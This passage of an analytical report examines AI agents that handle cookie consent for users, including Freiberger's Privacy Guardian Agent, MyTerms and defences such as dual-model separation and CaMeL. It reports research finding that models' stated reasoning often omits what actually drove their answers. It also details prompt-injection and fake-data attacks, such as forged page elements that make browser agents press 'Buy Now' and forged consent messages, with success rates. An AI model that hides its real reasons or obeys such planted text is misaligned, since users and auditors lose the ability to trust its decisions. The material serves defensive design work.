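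Kollnig gives the opposite example, writing that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* supported GPC early because they expected it to make them less dependent on Google, which can set the rules for online advertising through Chrome. Google's lobbying against the European signal also suggests that it expected to lose more than it would gain. But a company can oppose a law and still exploit its position once the law passes.

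A browser maker would find it harder to secretly bias a simple signal than to bias a language-model agent. It could choose the default, the wording of the setting and how many menus users have to open to reach it, but anyone can inspect all three. Lawmakers could regulate them directly and require websites to accept the same signal from independent extensions. They could also apply Germany's independence rule to browsers, but that would disqualify Chrome, leaving its users, a large share of the public, unable to send the signal.

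### Contracts that the user proposes

Some campaigners think improving consent is a mistake, because the company would still write the terms. Searls, co-founder of the non-profit Customer Commons, argues that consent is meaningless as long as websites set all the rules, provide all the mechanisms and keep all the records. He wants users to offer companies a contract instead.

The proposal is called MyTerms, and the technical standard IEEE 7012 describes how it works. The user's software offers a website one agreement from a short public list maintained by a neutral organisation. A strict agreement might let the company use data only for the service the user asked for, while a looser one might also permit analytics. The website's software accepts or declines, and if it accepts, both sides keep a copy of the agreement.

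MyTerms would avoid much of the manipulation described earlier. The agent wouldn't have to interpret the vendor's policy, because it would offer an agreement with known terms and need only a yes or no from the vendor. Unlike GPC, MyTerms would let the agent treat vendors differently, for example by offering looser terms to a trusted newspaper than to an unfamiliar shop. A human lawyer could check the short list of agreements once for all users.

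MyTerms would also change users' legal position. Benjamin Wright warned companies in 2001 that courts might treat P3P codes as a contract, and the exchange under MyTerms would be meant to create one. A company that accepted the terms and then sold the data would have broken an agreement with an identifiable person, who would hold a copy. But individual users seldom sue over a cookie and can struggle to show harm, so enforcement would probably still depend on regulators or group lawsuits.

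A website can also decline the user's terms. The user would then have to leave or accept the company's own terms. A large platform that people need for work or school could decline every offer without losing many users. An agent under pressure to finish a task might accept the platform's terms, and the platform's wording would matter again. MyTerms is more likely to succeed if the law requires websites to respond to users' software. Customer Commons has asked the European Parliament to keep Article 88b.

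## The Privacy Guardian Agent: stated reasons and questions to the user

The Privacy Guardian Agent, which Freiberger proposed in April 2026, relies on the user to notice its mistakes. It gives reasons for its decisions and asks the user for help with the difficult ones. Someone has to check its decisions because, unlike a GPC signal, an agent that accepts some requests and refuses others has to read the vendor's text and can misjudge it.

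Freiberger presents this as a middle way between judging every request, which few people have time to do, and full automation, which takes away the choice that consent is supposed to express. The proposal is a short position paper. Freiberger hasn't built or tested the agent, so nobody knows how well it would work.

### How the agent would decide

New users tend to give up on a tool that has too many setup questions, so the agent would start with a short self-assessment of how motivated users are to protect their privacy and how much they know about it. It would use their answers to assign them a privacy persona, a ready-made type with typical preferences. For an "Unconcerned" user, the agent might accept analytics cookies on news sites, while for a "Fundamentalist" it would refuse all third-party tracking. It could later adjust the profile using records of the user's behaviour stored on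 the user's device.

When a request arrives, a language model breaks the privacy policy down into data flows, as defined by contextual integrity. The agent assesses how sensitive the data are, whether the stated purposes suit the service, and how urgent the user's task seems. It quotes the passages that support its interpretation and estimates its own reliability, for example from the model's uncertainty or from consistency checks. It also flags contradictions, missing information and ambiguous language.

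The agent handles routine cases itself and refers uncertain or high-risk ones to the user, explaining what is unclear and why it matters to them. Users can read the reasons for any automatic decision and override it. If even "essential-only" consent carries an unacceptable risk, the agent warns the user and suggests another service.

Suppose an "Unconcerned" user opens a news site that asks to count its readers. The agent accepts and saves the sentence that describes the counting. The same user then opens a pregnancy app whose policy mentions "research partners". The agent asks the user about this one because health data are sensitive and the recipients are unclear.

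Some of these features create new opportunities for manipulation. Freiberger doesn't explain how urgency should affect a decision. If the agent asked fewer questions when its user seemed rushed, a vendor could add a countdown timer to the page. An agent provider could also earn commission on the alternative services the agent suggests.

Freiberger mentions capture and adversarial policies in one sentence, giving "a transparent rationale and robustness measures" as examples of guardrails. The paper doesn't specify the robustness measures or explain how a rationale would expose manipulation.

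### What a quotation can catch

A rationale is the reasons and quoted evidence that an agent gives for a decision. Requiring quotations is a good way to expose invented claims. For example, PRISMe's chat invented a claim about PayPal's auditors that it could not have supported with a quotation from the policy. A simple program can search the policy for each quotation and reject the rationale if any are missing.

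But a match proves only that the vendor published those words.

| What went wrong | Does the quotation match the policy? | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented a practice | No | Searching the policy for the quoted words |
| The policy is false | Yes | Monitoring the site's traffic, or investigating the company |
| The agent left out a harmful clause | Yes | Checking the policy against a fixed list of topics |
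| The provider raised the acceptance threshold | Yes | Comparing many decisions with what users want |
| A reassuring passage swayed the model | Yes | Repeating the decision without that passage |

An agent could have accurately quoted Avast's promise to anonymise the browsing data it shared, but the FTC alleged that the promise was false. Omissions are just as hard to spot. If a policy's first page promises never to sell personal data, but a clause 6,000 words later lets advertisers collect it directly, an agent that quotes only the first page will mislead its user even though the quote is accurate.

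The agent quotes the same evidence from the policy wherever the provider sets the threshold, so users can't detect a biased threshold from the quotes. Showing the score and the threshold would help an auditor, but most users don't know what a normal threshold is.

Someone also has to read the agent's reasons for them to be useful. An agent that makes 70 automatic decisions a day writes 25,550 rationales a year, and its user will probably read almost none of them. An auditor could read a sample, but this conflicts with Freiberger's recommendation that the agent keep only aggregated preference patterns, because a detailed history would reveal the user's habits and concerns. Storing each rationale on the user's device for a few weeks would be a reasonable compromise, although an auditor would miss any bias that took longer to notice.

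### Whether the stated reason drove the decision

Even an accurate quotation may have played no part in the agent's decision. Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and models often write unfaithful ones. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often as a result, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead justified the answer using the content of the question.

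Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a reassuring phrase in a privacy policy could similarly change the agent's decision without appearing in its rationale.

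The reliability estimate doesn't solve this. Repeated readings can show that a model's answer varies at random, but if a vendor's phrase shifts the answer the same way every time, the readings will match and the agent will be confident in the wrong answer.

An auditor can test an agent's stated reason by editing the policy. Suppose an agent accepts a request in 18 of 20 runs and cites a promise to delete data after 30 days. The auditor removes the promise, and the agent still accepts in 18 of 20 runs. The auditor restores the promise and removes a paragraph about how much the company values trust, and the agent accepts in only six. The trust paragraph, which the agent never mentioned, influenced the decision far more than the promise did. This test takes 60 runs per policy, so it suits occasional audits better than everyday use.

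Explanations don't reliably help people catch mistakes either. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Aydin and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice still influenced people's judgement, and findings that simpler privacy notices may not change what people disclose. Rationales are therefore probably more useful to auditors than to users.

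### Writing a policy to trigger a question

Escalation gives a vendor another way to get a "yes". In the earlier scoring example, vague wording had to lower the risk score enough for the agent to accept. Here it only has to make the agent unsure. The agent refuses a harmful practice that the vendor describes clearly, but asks the user if the description is ambiguous. If four in ten tired users then agree, the vendor's acceptance rate rises from zero to 40%.

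If a user visits 100 sites a day and 30% have unclear policies, the agent asks 30 questions, which take ten minutes at 20 seconds each. If more vendors learn that ambiguity works and the share rises to 50%, the user gets 50 questions. Each vendor adds only one question, so it has little reason to hold back, but together the vendors wear out the attention that the safeguard depends on. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describes the same problem with ordinary consent requests in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). It calls this click fatigue and warns that people stop reading the questions.

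The agent asks far fewer questions if it remembers earlier answers. McDonald and Cranor's estimate of how many different sites people visit implies four new sites a day, which would mean about one question a day. But policies change, and an agent running errands may visit many sites that its user would never have opened. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single request to an agent can set off a chain of actions across several services and other agents.

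An answer the user gives when tired can also affect later decisions. If the agent learns from its user's behaviour, as Freiberger suggests, it may infer from a few careless acceptances that the user doesn't mind sharing data with "partners". It would then stop asking about such sharing. The agent could avoid this by changing the profile only when the user edits it.

A better rule would be to refuse unclear requests for optional tracking without asking the user. European law supports this rule, because a request that is too vague can't produce valid consent. Asking the user doesn't solve this, because only the vendor can make the request clearer. The EDPB's guidelines cite earlier advice that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually not specific enough without more detail. They also require a request to name every company that wants to rely on the consent for its own purposes,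 so "partners" is not enough. The UK's rules are still very similar, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces them. Under its guidance, *What is valid consent?*, a vague, sweeping or confusing request is invalid.

The agent could then ask the user only when refusing would mean losing something, such as access to a service they need. Vendors would respond by making access depend on consent more often. The EDPB's guidelines give the example of a photo-editing app that won't work unless users agree to location tracking and targeted advertising. Neither is necessary for editing photos, so the consent isn't freely given, but the user still can't use the app without agreeing.

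A compromised agent may also misdescribe the action it asks the user to approve. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests requiring authentication for highly sensitive decisions, instead of a simple yes or no. Authentication would confirm that the user answered, but not that they understood the question. In the fine-print experiment, 38 of 39 people accepted a policy with a malicious clause.

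### How well people set permissions for agents

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how people answer an agent's questions. In the study, 205 people in the United States trained an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions about what data it could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. They could answer yes or no, either permanently or just this once. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

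No participant gave appropriate permissions for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of items. About 97% shared something unnecessary at least once, and 91% withheld something necessary.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly people protect their own interests. The researchers decided in advance what each tool needed, so someone who preferred not to give an assistant their passport details counted as mistaken. The participants were also most careful with sensitive data. They withheld Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases where a task needed them, and one of the items they overshared most was fairly harmless, the name of an online workspace.

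Participants shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they believed the task required them, and 38% of the time when they did not, according to the study's table. The accompanying text instead describes the first group as cases where the agent had presented unnecessary data as necessary, so it is unclear whether the agent misled these people or they made the mistake themselves. In either case, a vendor could probably get more consent by making its request look like part of the task.

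Some participants became more cautious when the agent asked for data it didn't need. The share who never gave a permanent "yes" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. This caution helps only when people can recognise the agent's mistake, and a vendor manipulating the agent would try to prevent that.

#### Predicting the answers

The researchers also built a model that predicted the participants' decisions using OpenAI's o3-mini and the choices of similar people. When it had to answer every request, it was right 85.1% of the time, but it approved 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse. When it answered only if it was highly confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 25.9% of requests. At those rates, a cautious agent using the model might decide 26 of every 100 requests, get one or two of those wrong, and ask the user about the other 74.

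That is more than twice the 30 questions in the invented example. The test was also fairly easy, because it included only decisions that participants had marked as permanent. But cookie banners are more repetitive than requests for tax records or passport scans, so a consent agent might decide a larger share of them without asking the user.

Privacy personas alone predicted participants' decisions poorly. With no past decisions to learn from, the model relied on demographics, experience with AI and stated privacy concerns, and its accuracy was 66.9%. Participants had allowed 69% of the requests, so approving every request would have been slightly more accurate, though it would have allowed everything they wanted to refuse. Past decisions on just one to four tasks raised the model's accuracy to 77.7%. An agent that starts from a questionnaire about attitudes should therefore ask the user about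 some concrete cases before it accepts anything by itself.

### Can an agent's "yes" count as consent?

Freiberger argues that the agent should be a decision-support tool, not a legal proxy that can consent in the user's place, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and specific. In Freiberger's view, the decision remains the user's own because the user sets up the profile, reviews high-stakes decisions and can audit past choices.

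That description fits the agent's questions better than its automatic acceptances. Suppose a user sets up a profile in March, and in June the agent accepts analytics cookies from a news site the user has never heard of. Before people consent, the EDPB's guidelines require that they know at least who wants the data, what kind of data it is, the purpose of each use and that they can withdraw consent. The agent may have read all this, but the user hasn't, and reading the rationale in July is too late.

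The user can still withdraw consent in July, but under the ICO's guidance this doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* adds that a withdrawal may not reach every agent involved in a task, and that other companies may already have stored the data.

The requirement for a clear affirmative act is easier to meet. The GDPR's recitals give choosing technical settings as an example, and the EDPB's guidelines mention browser settings as a possible remedy for click fatigue, if the settings meet the conditions for valid consent. A profile that the user deliberately configured might qualify. *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2025), a review of research on similar tools, points out that consent requires a deliberate action, so a profile that the agent inferred from the user's habits probably wouldn't qualify.

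Treating the agent as a legal proxy would not remove these problems. The ICO accepts that a third party can indicate someone's consent, but the company relying on that consent must show that the third party had authority and that the person was fully informed and chose freely. The ICO expects authority to be hard to verify in most cases, and considers third-party consent most suitable for people who lack the capacity to decide for themselves.

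Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, is more optimistic about proving authority. Under European law, an AI agent has no legal personality, so it is always a person who consents, and the agent's click generally binds that person only within the authority they gave it. Websites could check this authority through a certificate in the EU's planned digital identity wallets, such as permission to spend up to €100. A similar certificate might allow analytics cookies but forbid advertising. But Rida writes mainly about purchases. A shop can learn most of what it needs to know from a spending limit, whereas a website could not tell from a cookie certificate whether the user knew who was collecting the data.

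Manipulation makes the consent even weaker. Rida notes that mistake and fraud can invalidate an agreement, and that the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive users. Aydin and colleagues warn that an AI tool's help could itself count as an influence that undermines consent, especially if the tool is manipulative. Vendors that paid for a captured agent's favour could therefore end up with invalid permissions, but that would deter them only if regulators investigated.

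It is also unclear who would be liable for a mistake. Freiberger and Aydin and colleagues leave the question open. Rida would first hold the business that collected the consent responsible, and then the company that supplied the tool, under contract or product liability law.

Despite these doubts, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *Innovation opportunities* that it is keen to explore agents that compare privacy policies with their users' preferences. It cites a survey in which two in five UK adults admitted to never reading cookie policies or settings. *Innovation opportunities* is part of a January 2026 report. As the law firm A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* points out, the report is not formal guidance, so a company couldn't rely on it to defend an agent's acceptances.

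None of these conditions apply to a refusal, which doesn't have to be informed or specific. The safest design under the GDPR would therefore refuse optional tracking automatically and ask the user before accepting anything. This would rule out the automatic acceptances that Freiberger wants for "Unconcerned" users, but those users would lose little, since a news site usually works just as well without analytics cookies.

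## Keeping policy text away from the part of the agent that acts

Freiberger did not specify robustness measures for the Privacy Guardian Agent, but research on prompt injection offers a fairly well-developed one. It divides the agent into a part that reads the vendor's text but can't act and a part that acts without reading that text. Researchers developed these designs for assistants that handle email, files, bookings and similar tasks, so applying them to privacy policies and cookie banners, as the example below does, is an extrapolation.

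### A reader that can only fill in a form

Willison (2023), a software developer, proposed an assistant with two language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, for example to send email. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumed that the quarantined model could go wrong at any moment, so ordinary software stores its output under a label. The privileged model can ask the software to display "summary 1" without reading the summary. The software passes the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only when that output is a choice from a fixed set of categories, which the software can check.

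*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this into the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In an example close to policy reading, a separate model reduces each job applicant's résumé to a fixed set of fields, such as years of experience, and the applicants are ranked using only those fields. The paper describes designs and case studies but reports no tests.

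A consent agent doesn't need the privileged model, because ordinary code can compare a form with a user profile. It could work in three steps:

1. A reader model receives the policy and fills in a form, with one row for each flow of data. The row gives the data type, the recipient, the purpose, the retention period and a supporting quotation. The reader has no tools.
2. Ordinary code checks that the entries are valid and that each quotation appears in the policy. It then compares the rows with the user profile and decides whether to accept, refuse or ask the user.
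3. A banner operator receives only the decision and carries it out. It never sees the policy.

The form uses contextual integrity's five elements but leaves out the sender and the subject, because the user is both for most cookies. Purpose and retention are the conditions under which the data move. For a request to upload an address book, the form would need to include the subject, since the data are about the user's contacts.

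Every entry except the quotation should come from a closed list that includes "unclear" and "not stated". Without those two options, the reader would have to guess who "partners" are. The code should count "not stated" against the vendor, so that if the reader misses a clause, the agent refuses or asks a question instead of accepting.

The quotation is the only free text on the form, so it could carry an injected instruction out of the reader. The code can show it to the user but should never pass it to another language model. Showing it still has some risk because, as Willison points out, an attacker can use the displayed text to trick the user.

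The reader should not receive the user profile either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a quarantined model can still leak any sensitive data it has. Without the profile, the reader has no user data to leak, and the vendor can't learn the user's preferences from the reader's behaviour.

A general browser agent can't avoid personal data so easily, because it works on pages that contain it. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on that uses a model on the user's device to mask private information before the agent sees the page. The add-on pauses the agent and asks the user about the most sensitive items. Its average detection accuracy was 75.4%, so it would miss some data.

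### One policy in three versions

Suppose a recipe site's policy says, "We record the recipes you view. We share this record with advertisers, who may keep it for 24 months." The banner offers only "Accept" and "Refuse". The user lets sites measure their own audience and keep the data for up to two years, but refuses advertising.

The table shows the results for the clean policy and for two versions that contain an injected instruction. The reader follows the injected instruction in both versions.

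| | Clean policy | Instruction to press "Accept" | Instruction to enter false values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Advertisers | No valid form | The site itself |
| Purpose | Advertising | No valid form | Audience measurement |
| Retention | 24 months | No valid form | 24 months |
| Quotation | "We share this record with advertisers" | No valid form | "We record the recipes you view" |
| Result of the code's checks | Pass | Fail | Pass |
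| Decision | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

The instruction to press "Accept" has no effect because the reader can't press anything and the form has no field for a click. If the reader writes "I have accepted the cookies" instead of filling in the form, the code discards the answer and refuses consent.

The instruction to enter false values gets the vendor its consent because the form is valid, the quotation is genuine, and the code can't detect that the quotation leaves out the advertisers. A word search would help. If the policy contains "advertisers" and the form has no row for advertising, the code can stop and ask the user. An injected instruction can't influence a word search, though a vendor could evade it by writing "partners" instead.

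*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent designs, finds the same limit in agents with two models. An injection can't add a tool call to the agent's fixed plan, but it can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer. If the plan branches on that answer, the attacker can choose the branch. A consent agent does little besides choose such a branch, because the quarantined model's answers determine whether it accepts or refuses. Separation therefore protects it less than it protects an assistant that would take the same steps whatever the text said.

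### Tracking where each value came from

The two-model design has a known weakness: the quarantined model can return false values. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. An instruction in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead.

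CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tries to prevent this by tracking data. Before anything reads the notes, a model turns the user's request into a short program. Special software runs the program and tags every value with its source and, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data also counts as untrusted. Before each action, the software checks the tags against security rules. An address taken from the notes would fail a rule that recipients must be trusted, so the software would block the email or ask the user.

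Every value on a consent form comes from the vendor, so if untrusted values could never lead to a consequential action, the agent could never accept anything because of what a policy says. A more useful rule would let the agent refuse or ask the user because of what the form says, but accepting would also require evidence that the vendor didn't write, such as the user's own answer or an independent review of the site. In the recipe example, the agent would then respond to the false form by asking the user, or by refusing if it refuses optional tracking by default.

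### What separation costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in early tests CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance.

A later test by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, was less encouraging. They tried attacks that contain no instructions and instead disguise the attacker's text as data the agent trusts, such as the name of an email's sender. For example, the body of an email might imitate the punctuation that separates emails in the agent's input, then add a fake message from a colleague. The mail software still treats this as one email, but the language model reads it as two. The model was often fooled even when the imitation was inexact, with dollar signs in place of quotation marks.

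The researchers added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against agents based on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. With no added defence, 49.1% succeeded. Separating the two models without tracking data reduced this to 25.0%. The remaining attacks succeeded because the fake data still made the quarantined model return wrong values. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as when data determines which branch of the code runs, stopped every attack.

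But strict mode completed only about 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks (36.5%), compared with 83 (86.5%) for the agent without an added defence. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% of attacks through because a programming error removed the "untrusted" tag from extracted values. Separation therefore also depends on correct code, which Willison had worried about in 2023.

The two accounts of CaMeL don't necessarily conflict, since Choi and colleagues used new attacks and report how many fewer tasks a stricter mode completes. The result for the stricter mode is probably more relevant to consent, where indirect influence is the main problem. But a consent agent could lose far fewer tasks, because it can usually carry on after refusing optional cookies, whereas an assistant that can't use an address from a document often can't finish its job.

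Some lighter-weight defences gave partial protection. With Progent, which restricts an agent's actions using a set of rules, 22.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 81.4% of the tasks. Adding random characters to the names of data fields, so that an attacker couldn't imitate them, let 28.7% of attacks through, and the agent completed 83.3% of the tasks.

A policy could use the same trick on a consent agent by including text that looks like the end of the policy, followed by what seems to be a favourable note from a trusted reviewer. The agent can reduce this risk by giving the reader one document at a time, with no reviews included.

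### The banner is vendor text too

The banner operator never sees the policy, but it has to work with a banner that the vendor also wrote. If the operator is a language model, the vendor can try the same attacks through the banner.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated one on three real browser agents: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. These agents give the model a numbered list of the elements on a page. The researchers wrote a product review containing what looked like a list entry for a "Read More" button, numbered to match the real "Buy Now" button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model chose "Read More" and the agent's software pressed "Buy Now". Claude in Chrome asked the user for confirmation first, but didn't identify the element it was about to click.

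A cookie banner could include a fake "Reject all" entry with the accept button's number. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas gave each element a random identifier that the attacker couldn't predict. But Choi and colleagues assume that the website is honest and that the attacker can only post on it. Random identifiers wouldn't stop a dishonest vendor from giving the real accept button a misleading label in the page's code.

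A rule-based operator like Consent-O-Matic avoids this problem on banners it has rules for. If the decision was to refuse, code in the browser could also block any message that reports an acceptance to the site's consent platform. This would be a user-side version of Hossen's gate, which rejected every unauthorised approval. Hossen notes that an attacker who knows about the gate can steer the agent to another route with the same effect. A vendor could likewise record acceptances in a format that the browser doesn't recognise, so the check would work best with widely used consent platforms.

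Limiting which tools an agent can use isn't enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still leak data in a plausible email. Similarly, an agent with permission to click a banner can click "Accept".

### Training and filters

Developers train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, and this has helped. The 935 older attacks in AgentDojo all relied on such instructions, and only 0.2% of them succeeded against GPT-5.2 when it had no added defence.

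That figure doesn't apply to every attack. In Hossen's undefended attack runs, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, obeyed the note all 18 times. The AgentDojo attacks had been public for some time, while Hossen's note read like a normal step in the user's task, as a vendor's instruction could.

An input filter is a separate program that looks for attacks before the model reads the text. Llama Prompt Guard 2, from Meta, detected 34.9% of the older attacks and none of the 108 that used fake data. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, which instead checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108. It sent the other 14 to a human but gave the right reason for only one, so a reviewer who followed the stated reasons would have investigated the wrong problem in the other 13.

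Choi and colleagues also tried removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters before the model read the text. In a separate test of six models, this cut the success rate of attacks using fake data in a common format from 31–43% to at most 3%. Removing the characters also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 10 to 17 percentage points, because web addresses and file paths need them. The loss might be smaller for a policy reader, which works mostly with prose.

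### Checking the form against other evidence

An agent could have several models fill in the form. Suppose three models each misread a harmful clause as harmless 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time and all three 0.1% of the time. An agent that accepted only when all three judged the clause harmless would therefore rarely accept a harmful one, but it would also refuse more harmless requests. If each model wrongly objected to 5% of those, the agent would refuse about 14%.

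Several readings would catch random mistakes better than deliberate deception, because a vendor's manipulation makes the errors less independent. The fake data described above worked to some extent on all six models that Choi and colleagues tested, which came from three companies. A vague clause could also lead every model to read it as harmless.

The agent could catch a vendor that shows agents a different text by comparing the policy it downloads with a copy from an archive or from other users' ordinary browsers. Code can do the comparison, so nothing in the text could influence it. Some differences would be innocent, because companies update their policies and write separate versions for different countries. The comparison would not catch a vendor that shows everyone the same misleading policy.

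The agent can also compare the form with what the site does. If the form lists no advertising and the browser then contacts a known advertising network, the agent can withdraw consent and block the connection. To pass this check, a vendor would have to change its behaviour, not just its wording. But this check can't detect how long a company keeps data or what it sells later.

### Attackers who adapt

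A defence that works against known attacks may fail once the attacker can study it. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) improved attacks and defences in turn. One simulated agent held sensitive information about a person, and another tried to get it by email or message. After each round, a more powerful model read the transcripts and rewrote the attacker's instructions, trying 30 lines of attack in parallel. It then rewrote the defender's instructions.

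The researchers measured "leak velocity", which is 100% if the defender gives away everything in its first action and 0% if it never gives anything away. The table shows the results for the five scenarios they used in the search.

| Attacker's method | Defender's instructions | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | General advice to protect privacy | 3.4% |
| Claim that the person has consented and that the matter is urgent | General advice to protect privacy | 76.0% |
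| Claim that the person has consented and that the matter is urgent | Get explicit confirmation from the person | 2.5% |
| Send a consent message posing as the person | Get explicit confirmation from the person | 42.2% |
| Send a consent message posing as the person | Verify the sender's identity at every step | 7.1% |

The attacker sent the fake consent from its own account, which a human would probably have noticed. The researchers had trouble finding an attack that increased the leaks further, but one may still exist.

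The methods also worked in 100 other scenarios, where the strongest version of the impersonation attack had a leak velocity of 32.4% against the demand for confirmation and 4.9% against identity checks. But the identity checks needed a model that could follow detailed instructions. When the defender was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, the checks reduced the leak velocity only from 17.1% to 16.1%. In a small live test with a real Outlook account, ChatGPT Atlas running GPT-5.1 accepted the forged consent in three of five attempts.

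A vendor could forge consent more simply, by claiming on its page that the user agreed on an earlier visit. In the form-based design, the form would have no field where the reader could enter this claim. The code would look for any earlier answer in the agent's own records, so the check wouldn't depend on a model following instructions.

Vendors could also run a search like this on their live sites. Each visiting agent's answer shows whether a new wording worked, and a popular site could try hundreds of versions in a day. A realistic test of a consent agent should therefore let the attacker rewrite the policy repeatedly after seeing the agent's decisions. It should also include requests that the user wants to accept, as Hossen did with approvals, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

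### Which measures address which problems

The ratings in this table are judgements, not test results. The table includes measures from earlier sections. "Ignored refusals" means tracking that continues after the agent has refused it.

| Measure | Wording | Page design | Injected instructions | Capture | Ignored refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reader with a fixed form | Partly, by exposing unclear or missing terms | No | Blocks actions but not false values | No | No |
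| Rule-based banner operator with a final check | No | Yes, on banners it knows | Yes, if they are in the banner | No | No |
| Model training and input filters | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Readings by several models | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Comparison with an independent copy | Only if agents get a different text | No | Only if agents get a different text | No | No |
| Monitoring and blocking data flows | Exposes some false claims | No | Exposes some false values | No | Yes, for tracking in the browser |
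| Questions to the user | Partly | Partly | Partly | No, if the provider picks the questions | No |
| Binding opt-out signal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, since there is little to bias | Only if regulators enforce it |
| Independence rules for providers | No | No | No | Yes, for financial ties | No |
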